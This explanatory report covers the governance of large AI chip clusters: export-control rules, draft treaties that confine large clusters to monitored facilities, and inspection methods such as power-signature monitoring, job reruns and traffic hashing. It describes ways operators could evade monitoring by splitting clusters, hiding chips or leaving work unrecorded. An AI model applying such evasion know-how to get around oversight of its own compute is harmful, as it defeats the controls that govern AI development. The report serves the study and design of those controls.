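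The bureau expected about ten applications. An operator that failed to get approval could still apply for ordinary licenses, so it risked little by trying.

The program extended an older one for companies in China and India, which included Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory chip factories in China. In August 2025 the bureau announced that it would end both companies' approvals, and it later gave them annual licenses instead. It did this to tighten policy, without accusing either company of a breach. The government was therefore willing to withdraw approvals that companies had relied on while building expensive factories.

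### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

Buyers based in 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could generally get chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent out enough computing power for others to train the largest models. The existing strict controls on China and other countries under arms embargoes stayed in place. All other countries, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced limits on quantity.

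The bureau set these limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed that the November 2026 rule on remote access also uses. At about 16,000 TPP for an H100, they convert as follows:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | One buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 |
| Country allocation | All buyers with ordinary licenses in one country | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | About 49,000 |
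| National authorization | One approved operator in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 317,000 |
| Universal authorization | One approved operator based in the United States or a listed ally | A share of the operator's total computing | Depends on the operator |

The small-order exception counted a buyer's purchases from all sellers toward one annual limit. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that it would stay below the limit, and the seller sent the certificate to the bureau. This was a simple way to address customers splitting their orders among suppliers, but it depended on the buyer being honest.

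The bureau would normally approve ordinary licenses until a country had used up its allocation, and refuse them after that. It could double the allocation for a country whose government gave suitable security assurances.

The 2024 program was split into national and universal authorizations. An operator needed a separate national authorization for each country, and each depended on an arrangement between the operator's government and the United States. A universal authorization let a company build in many countries under one approval, but the company had to keep most of its computing at home or in allied countries, with at most 7% in any one country outside the allied group and 25% in all such countries combined. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing there.

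If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorization. Requiring both is one way to settle whether a license should bind the landlord or the tenant, at least when the tenant runs the machines. A customer who only rented computing time would not need authorization.

### How an operator would exceed the ordinary limit

Suppose a Polish cloud company had wanted to install 60,000 H100s near Warsaw by the end of 2025. The chips would have had a combined TPP of 960 million, more than Poland's whole allocation through 2027, and the company would have had to share that allocation with every other Polish buyer using ordinary licenses. The small-order exception would have allowed the company about 1,700 chips a year.

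With a national authorization, the company could have had about 99,000 H100s in Poland by the last quarter of 2025 and 267,000 a year later. None of them would have counted against Poland's allocation. In return, it would have disclosed its customers, met the security standards, reported its chips twice a year and let the bureau audit its records and buildings.

An American competitor with a million H100s worldwide could have used a universal authorization to put up to 70,000 of them in Poland. To install more there, it would first have had to build elsewhere, mainly in the United States.

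The bureau set the national limits to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. That forecast has held up fairly well. The limit for late 2026 is about 267,000 H100s. Epoch AI's growth figures suggest that the largest single site reached about that size around August 2025, so an approved operator would now be about 15 months behind the largest site. But the limit for 2027 was only 19% higher and stayed flat all year, so the gap would soon have widened unless the bureau revised the limit.

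### Conditions on security and training

The rule's security standards were much more specific than the "safety architecture" in Microsoft's 2023 plan. Data centers had to meet controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Operators needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces.

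Some conditions addressed dangers specific to AI chips abroad. Operators needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, which would matter if a host government turned hostile. Applicants for a national authorization had to explain how they would prove that their chips had not left the country. The bureau suggested measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a nearby secure server. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a slow response may mean that the chip has moved.

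To make models harder to steal, operators had to limit how fast data could leave any system connected to the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. If the limit was high enough for someone to copy all the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, carefully checked interface. Copying a terabyte of weights in six months requires a speed of about 63 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot sends out text faster than that, so most public services would have needed the narrow interface.

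The training condition is the one most like the rules a licensed facility would have to follow. Without the bureau's permission, an authorized operator could not train a model of that size outside the United States and the listed allies, or rent computing for such training to a company based elsewhere. It could adjust an existing model, using up to 25% of the computation that went into the original. It could also run finished models for customers without new restrictions.

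The Polish company's 60,000 chips could have carried out 10^26 operations in about 19 days at full theoretical speed. The site would therefore have had enough computing power for the forbidden training, and only the condition would have prevented it. The bureau could use usage logs, records and audits to enforce the condition, but the published conditions did not provide for inspectors to check individual computing jobs.

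An operator that broke the rules could lose its authorization in one country or worldwide, along with future chips and export licenses. A company with sites in 20 countries would have had a strong reason to follow the rules at all of them. But an operator that lost its authorization did not automatically have to switch off the chips it already had.

### Reasons for the rule and objections to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that every export of chips or models increased the risk that China would obtain them, and cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also wanted foreign companies to have enough computing to find useful applications, and American developers to be able to build some clusters abroad. As a compromise, it set limits with exceptions for secure operators. It expected the limits to delay the spread of the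 largest clusters, which would give the government time to study the risks of each generation of models and developers time to prepare safeguards.

Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, called the rule "misguided" and said it would weaken American competitiveness while restricting technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, argued that the rule would give Chinese competitors much of the world market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident that the company could meet the security standards, but in February 2025 he asked the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits. He feared that customers in restricted countries would turn to China if they could not count on future supplies.

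The prediction of lost sales is hard to test because the limits were never enforced. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. That share includes the exempt allies, so the limits would have applied to a fairly small part of the existing market. They would have hurt future projects more, especially in the Gulf. Whether China could have taken those sales also depends on how many good chips its manufacturers could spare.

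Governments objected to their place in the ranking. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, and the European Commission complained that the rule treated countries in a single market differently. Poland, a close military ally of the United States, protested at being left out. The bureau had based the list on defensible criteria: each country's controls against diversion, and whether its companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. But the published rule did not explain how each country had scored. A quantity limit that applied equally everywhere would avoid this dispute, but it would not take into account how far each government could be trusted.

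### The withdrawal in May 2025

Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, and with the main security standards from January 15, 2026. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule. It said the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

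On May 15, the day the Diffusion rule's first requirements would have taken effect, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. The rule would have forced the campus to grow much more slowly or stay much smaller. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, the campus could hold about 5.9 million H100-equivalents. To keep that within 7% of their computing, American operators would have needed 84 million between them, more than the whole world was likely to have bought by the end of 2026. The rule would have been a constraint even though the campus will take years to fill and the UAE's own companies could have used national authorizations for part of it.

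### Licenses for the Gulf, deal by deal

Microsoft had already obtained licenses for the UAE under Biden. Axios reported in December 2024 that one of them required the company to keep out staff of Chinese organizations and people from countries under US arms embargoes. In November 2025 Smith wrote that the Biden-era licenses had let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the country. New licenses from September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more, under stricter technical safeguards. Together, these equal roughly 26,000 H100s, about half of what the Diffusion rule would have allocated to ordinary buyers in the UAE.

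Later that month the Commerce Department let two Gulf companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting conditions. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each approval covered over 70,000 H100-equivalents, well above the Diffusion rule's ordinary allocation for a whole country.

Negotiating each deal lets the government match the conditions to the buyer. It can also trade chips for investment or diplomatic favors, which gives it reasons unrelated to security to approve a sale. Export licenses are confidential by law, so outsiders know the conditions mainly from what companies and officials reveal, and outsiders can't tell whether G42 accepted the same terms as Microsoft. Under the Diffusion rule, anyone could have read the standards and seen which operators the bureau had approved.

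### New rules in 2026

A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, made it possible to sell some advanced chips to China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that the buyer has shown adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance. The rule also limits total shipments of each chip to China to half the volume that goes to American customers, but it does not stop one buyer from collecting a large number.

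The November 2026 rule on remote access also tightened controls on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster reports that it restored earlier license requirements for many countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there could end up in China. In those five countries, buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

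That exemption resembles a universal authorization with most of its conditions removed. Under the Diffusion rule, an American cloud company in Malaysia would have had to meet the security standards and keep its share there below 7%. Under the new rule, it can skip the license because of who owns it, while a Malaysian company with better security has to apply for one. An owner's nationality is much quicker to check than a data center's security, but it is a poor guide to how well the operator guards its chips or what it does with them.

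The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release that uses the administration's term for AI, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The bureau seemed keen to distance itself from the rule. An agency that doubts a rule may not enforce it vigorously, and the same would be true of a domestic licensing agency that inherited a policy it disliked.

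### Limits abroad and none at home

The export rules show that officials can turn a vague idea like "secure data center" into conditions that an auditor can check, largely by borrowing existing government standards. They also show that a large operator will accept conditions to get chips, as Microsoft did in the UAE. There is less evidence about whether the conditions work, because the Diffusion rule never came into force. No operator had to pass its annual security check, and the bureau never had to refuse buyers because their country had reached its allocation.

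The rule also differed from a concentration limit in its purpose, which was to keep the most advanced training in the United States and allied countries. An American company could still gather as many chips as it liked at home, and the requirement to keep half its computing there would have encouraged it to build at home. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would apply the same limits to the site in Memphis as to one in Abu Dhabi.

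The government also has more leverage over foreign buyers than over the owners of America's largest clusters, who already have their chips. An operator in the UAE that rejects the conditions does not get the chips, and one that violates the conditions can lose the next shipment, which matters a great deal when new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A domestic regulator could also threaten the American owners' future supply, but to enforce a limit on what they now own, it would have to be willing to order them to switch machines off.

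## 2025: treaty drafts that allow large clusters only in monitored facilities

MIRI's draft treaty would let governments decide whether a large cluster on their own territory may run at all, a power the export rules did not give them. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would later join. Large clusters could operate only in monitored facilities, and nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The purpose is to prevent anyone, for decades if necessary, from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of mental work.

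The two governments would sit on an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A new Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate the monitoring. The body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Why 16 chips

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is low. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Two standard eight-chip servers are exactly at the limit. Adding a third in the same building would create a covered cluster, which is allowed only in a facility the government has declared. The limit is harder to evade because the draft counts chips together if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over any connection.

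The sixteen-chip figure comes from the training thresholds. *If Anyone Builds It* assumes that a good training run achieves half of an H100's 8-bit speed, so sixteen chips would manage about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, a small group could cheat on the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7 days, but it would have to keep one job running undetected for 2 years to break the ban at 10^24.

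The obvious way around this is to split a cluster into small groups. If a hundred hidden groups of 16 chips could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft forbids that, but each group would look legal by itself. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI concedes that nobody can reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. Police would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with data center technicians.

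### Moving chips into monitored facilities

Article V of the draft would give each government 120 days to find its covered clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. Large private sites would stay in place, but a university with 40 H100s might have to ship them to a monitored data center and use them over the internet. The university could not instead split the chips into three groups small enough to be allowed, because the draft prohibits breaking up a cluster to avoid the rule.

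The facilities have to be easy to inspect. Scher and colleagues suggest that an inspection team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments would also try to house AI chips separately from other computers, since mixing them may make it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues don't insist on separation, because operators often house the two together today and separating them might cause more trouble than it saves.

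After the move, each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chip. Each transfer would need the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a thousand chips as scrap and secretly set them up elsewhere.

Consolidation could also happen in stages. In one version, governments would deal with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30. This follows the order in which intelligence agencies are likely to find them, but it gives the owners of smaller sites time to hide their chips. Those sites still pose a risk, since 10,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

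The 120-day deadline may be too short for the smaller clusters, because there may not be enough data center space for their chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the big sites within days or weeks, but acknowledge that governments might have to build more space before the smaller clusters could move. If half of the 3.4 million chips that belonged to smaller or unknown owners at the end of 2025 had to move, they would need more room than Colossus 2 provides. The US government might also have to pay owners for what it took, since the Constitution requires compensation for private property taken for public use.

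### What a monitored facility may do

Running existing models would stay legal, and so would work unrelated to AI. The rules for training depend on its size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body receives the code, the data and an estimate of the computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the body can pause it later if the model shows worrying abilities.
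- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Further training of existing models has a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have published weights. Governments cannot recall these models, but they can try to limit how much people improve them.

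A monitored facility could break the rules within minutes, since Colossus 2 at full theoretical speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 11. Periodic visits would not stop a determined operator, and the draft provides for continuous monitoring on site. A country that abandoned the treaty could break the limits just as quickly. A party must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, but a government that wanted to race ahead could expel the inspectors without waiting.

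Scher and colleagues considered a harsher version that would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to react. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, but this means that every large licensed site could quickly be switched to forbidden training.

### Permission from a remote governor

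*Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes controlling clusters remotely instead of gathering them in inspected facilities. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In an example in the essay's appendixes, a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. That is about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or roughly 60 times MIRI's limit.

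The governor permits a certain amount of computation, and once the chips have used it, they stop unless the governor permits more. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* adds that each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would directly limit the size of a cluster. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chips, though Aguirre also suggests requiring signatures from several parties.

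Aguirre would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and an AI system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100s. The training total includes the computation used to prepare data and that used for any larger model that helped produce the data. Without that rule, a developer could train a small model on a huge model's answers and report only the small model's computation.

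These caps are far looser than MIRI's. The training cap is twice the compute Grok 4 used, so every model known in 2025 would have been legal. It would also be easier to introduce, because the United States could begin alone by asking companies to stop any run above the cap. Registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP and the hardware rules would follow within about a year, and an international agency would come later.

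Aguirre and MIRI disagree most about whether today's chips are secure enough. Aguirre thinks they already have the hardware for a first version of the locks, which he compares to the feature that lets Apple lock a stolen phone. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could exploit weaknesses in current chips, and estimate that good protection needs two to five more years of development. Their caution seems right for a treaty between rivals, because the locks would have to resist a government with physical possession of the chips and plenty of time, rather than a phone thief. If the locks become that strong, much of the case for moving chips into central facilities disappears.

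### Licenses for chips and for developers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes metering similar to Aguirre's but without a permanent connection. A national regulator or treaty body would issue hardware operators licenses with a time limit or a FLOP quota. Software on the chip would count operations and stop the chip, or slow it severely, when the quota ran out. The operator could deliver the next license on a physical device, so the method would also work in a building with no internet connection.

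A regulator that wants to review any job above 10^25 FLOP on a cluster of 10,000 H100s could give each chip a quota of 10^21 FLOP, enough for about 12 days at full 16-bit speed. The operator would then have to apply again, and the regulator could refuse. But the counter includes both training and answering users' questions, so chips running a busy chatbot would use up their quotas just as fast. An operator could also divide a large training run among many chips so that each stays within its quota.

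Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version using firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year, but it would be vulnerable to tampering and forged licenses. Protection built into the hardware would take several years.

*A Narrow Path* focuses more on developers than on chips. National regulators would run the licensing system and could shut down a training run or a whole project and permanently revoke licenses. Before deploying a system, developers would need a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. In a policy brief, ControlAI proposes turning governments' existing AI safety institutes into these regulators.

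The plan depends on regulators being independent of politicians, which is hard to guarantee anywhere and harder still in a one-party state such as China. An American government that doubted the Chinese regulator's independence would not be much reassured by its licenses. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by letting each rival send its own inspectors.

| Proposal | Threshold | Who needs permission | Permitted use | Supervisor |
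|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The site, which its government declares | Existing models, non-AI work and training up to 10^24 FLOP, with approval above 10^22 | Coalition Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Keep the Future Human | A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s | The company that holds the hardware | Training up to 10^27 FLOP and running a system at up to 10^20 FLOP/s | A remote governor and a national agency, later an international one |
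| ControlAI | Models above set levels of computation and general ability | The developer | Deployment with a valid safety case | An independent national regulator |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | For example, 10^20 FLOP/s or 10^25 FLOP | The hardware operator | Computing within the license's quota or time limit | A national regulator or treaty body |

### Is the training limit too low?

MIRI's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A training run of that size costs only around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, used four times as much computation. Existing laws are much less strict. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. Those laws impose duties on developers but don't ban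 training at those levels.

MIRI answers that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's accuracy at predicting text, but not which abilities the model will gain. These predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

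The argument supports a low limit, but not specifically 16 chips. At the rate MIRI assumes, 16 chips would need about 1,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training, and 64 chips would need 250. If matching that model were the only danger, governments could allow much larger unmonitored clusters and would have far fewer to search for. The stricter limit makes sense mainly as protection against better algorithms. MIRI expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect, and by then a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model.

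### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI believes the recent decline has been faster. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two to keep the same protection. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would reach the level of a single home computer after roughly four years.

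If governments left the limit unchanged, it would protect less over time. After about six years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

These projections may overstate how fast progress would be under a treaty. The past trend comes from companies that competed fiercely and tested new ideas on ever larger clusters. A ban on large training runs would slow those tests even if research stayed legal, but nobody knows by how much.

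Falling hardware prices add to the problem. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given level of computing performance falling about 30% a year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster at MIRI's limit would cost about $84,000 after five years, so many more people could afford to break the rule.

Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest basing the size of each reduction on tests across a broad set of tasks, lowering the threshold when a model matches earlier results with less computation. If a new model needed only a third as much, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24. This is better than guessing, but it works only after someone has trained the more efficient model. Repeated reductions would still move the threshold closer to what home computers can do.

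One reader of MIRI's post thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about 28 hours. If the reader is right, limits on chip concentration can't prevent superintelligence once someone finds the method.

### Why MIRI would also restrict research

To slow progress in algorithms, Article VIII of MIRI's draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

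Sudden advances are also part of the reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of about seven. Another advance like that could make a previously safe threshold dangerous with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialized chips from the start.

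Monitored facilities would help enforce the research rules. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Outside the facilities, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make such oversight conceivable.

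It would still be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A few people can develop an idea on ordinary computers, without a large building that satellites could photograph. American courts might also object. The United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but it is unsettled whether this violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case against a magazine could have brought the question to the Supreme Court, but the government dropped it.

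In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could concentrate their draft on training because they thought existing models couldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence just by running. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading developers, so a monitored facility could obey every training limit while its models worked on forbidden algorithms. A treaty signed today would have to detect the creation of new models and also supervise what models do, which Scher and colleagues warned is much harder.

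### Central facilities and authoritarian governments

These arrangements would help a government that wanted to control its citizens' use of AI, because it would know where the large clusters were, have monitors inside them and keep files on researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse such powers, but consider the present course more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would hold unmatched economic and military power. They propose multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency as safeguards.

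Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who thinks it is distant will compare the treaty with today's industry and see a large increase in state power. The safeguards also have a gap, because the treaty is designed to stop dangerous AI development rather than political repression. A government could use an existing model to read its citizens' messages without breaking any limit on training. Owners of small clusters would also be more vulnerable if they had to move their chips to monitored sites. A newspaper, for example, could lose access to its chips if officials pressured the site's operator.

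Aguirre acknowledges that his plan resembles a nationalization of computing, though he prefers it to governments merging with AI companies. The plan would expose less private information than on-site inspections, since the governor could receive usage figures without seeing data or models. It could also spread power by requiring any three of five governors to approve more computation, so that no single government could authorize a forbidden run or switch off a site. But stopping a dangerous run would then take three refusals, whereas under MIRI's draft either the United States or China can refuse approval alone.

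## 2025 and 2026: how inspectors would verify what a licensed facility does

An inspector who can refuse a training run still has to find out whether the operator is already doing one on other chips in the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the chips ran the jobs the operator declared, that those jobs followed the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that nobody keeps a large undeclared cluster elsewhere. A cheater will target the weakest check, so doing the other three very well helps little.

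Hunting for undeclared clusters is mostly police and intelligence work. The rest happens inside the licensed facility and starts at the gate.

### From the gate to the rack

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each government to give inspectors a register of the chips in every covered cluster, listing their type, number, location, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Before counting the chips, inspectors would want to check the building for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which does this at nuclear sites by comparing each site with its plans, partly during construction.

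Inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on a register are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 100 are missing, the inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same confidence. If 16 are missing, the most that MIRI would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, they need to check about 17,000, and a full count may be simpler.

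A count of chips is out of date as soon as a truck leaves with some of them, so someone has to watch the entrances. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. It let inspectors stay permanently outside certain former missile plants and weigh, or in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile. They could not enter the plants. American and Chinese inspectors could jointly monitor the gate of a data center in the same way, but they would have to check many more vehicles, because a server with eight AI chips fits in an ordinary van.

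Cameras would cover the racks between counts. Data centers already have security cameras, but inspectors would need ones that reveal tampering. The IAEA monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

Permanent inspectors also have precedents. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector on site. Two inspectors at each of the 99 large sites in Epoch AI's catalogue would total about 200, although round-the-clock cover would take several times as many. The consultants of 1946 expected to need 300 inspectors for a single uranium plant.

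*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously by itself. Inspection also can't reveal much about what the chips are computing. For example, a camera can show that a chip stayed in its rack all month, but not whether it was used to answer questions or train a model.

### Measuring power and network traffic

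A chip's power use varies with the work it does, and chips that share a training job exchange a lot of data. Sensors outside the chips can record both, so inspectors don't have to trust software that the operator controls.

Baker and colleagues think that precise measurement might take one sensor per chip, which means making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be much cheaper but would leave larger errors. Some of the hardware that links AI chips is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip, so network taps, which are devices that copy traffic, would require a redesign to capture everything. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but capture less.

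*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the power method on one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognize the declared work, which consisted of a small language model reading prompts, the same model writing text, and the chip sitting idle. The program had no examples of training. Kimpson then ran it on recordings with 188 short bursts of training hidden among the declared work. It detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

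This approach is attractive because inspectors only need to know what permitted work looks like and don't have to predict every way of disguising forbidden work. But the monitor's reliability depends on the reference recordings. If the recordings leave out some of the declared work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the inspectors at least know that something is wrong. If the operator has corrupted the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training. The inspectors could supervise the recording and later test the monitor by running training of their own, although Kimpson found that such a test doesn't expose every failure.

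This was a bench test with one chip and a tiny model, not a trial in a working data center. At the same error rate, a site with 100,000 chips and a probe on each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips trigger them at once, as a large training run should cause, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work.

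Inspectors can't use a sensor that recognizes training to identify which model is running or what data it is being trained on. For that they need the operator's records and a way to check them.

### Rerunning a declared job

Suppose a facility declares that its chips run one approved chatbot. For every answer, the operator stores the question, the answer, the model version and the settings. It also gives the inspectors a hash of that record, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single letter of the record. The inspectors can't read the record from the hash.

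At the end of the month the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching records to a computer that both sides trust. The computer recalculates each hash to confirm that the record is the original. It then runs the same model on the same question and compares the new answer with the stored one. An operator who had used the chips for something else would have to invent records to fill the time, and an invented answer should fail the comparison.

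Inspectors would check a permitted training run in much the same way. The operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, the inspectors choose two neighboring copies, and the trusted computer repeats the training between them with the declared code and data. The result should nearly match the later copy. Inspectors have to accept small differences because AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might forge results it never computed. Catching forgeries requires further tests, which researchers are still developing.

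The same records can help enforce limits on research. For example, if the rules restrict AI-written training data, inspectors could run detection software on the data, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests.

Inspectors can detect false records by checking a random sample. If a share p of the records is false, k checks have a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of catching at least one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a large site needs no more checks than a small one to detect the same rate of falsification.

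The number of checks inspectors would need depends on the training limit. Colossus 2 could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes. If each record represents the same amount of computing and every false record fails its rerun, rerunning about 400 records a day would give a 96% chance of catching a hidden run of that size, whether the operator did it in a day or spread it over a month. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, four reruns a day would be enough. Real records would be messier, but the number of reruns doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

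The harder part is making sure the inspectors get a hash of everything. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between the data center and the outside world to hash all the traffic. Simple optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the device sends to the inspectors, so neither side would need to trust a processor the other had supplied. They have published only a design, and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

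Such a device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network. It wouldn't stop the training or detect what people carry out of the building, so the cameras and the gate would still be needed.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

An operator could keep accurate records of some work and leave out the rest, so inspectors also add up the chip-hours the records account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, describes the aim as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

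A site with 100,000 H100s would have 72 million chip-hours to account for over 30 days. If inspectors matched 70 million of these to declared jobs and idle time, the other 2 million could be just measurement error. But they would also be enough for about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, assuming 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. This is almost three times MIRI's limit and about 3% of a run of 10^26 FLOP.

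The same inspection could be good enough for one license and useless for another. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they expect external sensors to leave large error margins even when they work well. That precision would suit a license that forbids only the largest training runs. MIRI's limit is so low that an unexplained 3% at a single big site would be too much.

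### Switching off what nobody can check

Under MIRI's rule, chips must be shut off if nobody can verify their use, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. This is about the easiest claim to check, because a rack that draws no power isn't training anything. The rule also gives operators a reason to help inspectors, since a company that obstructed them would have to leave its expensive facility idle.

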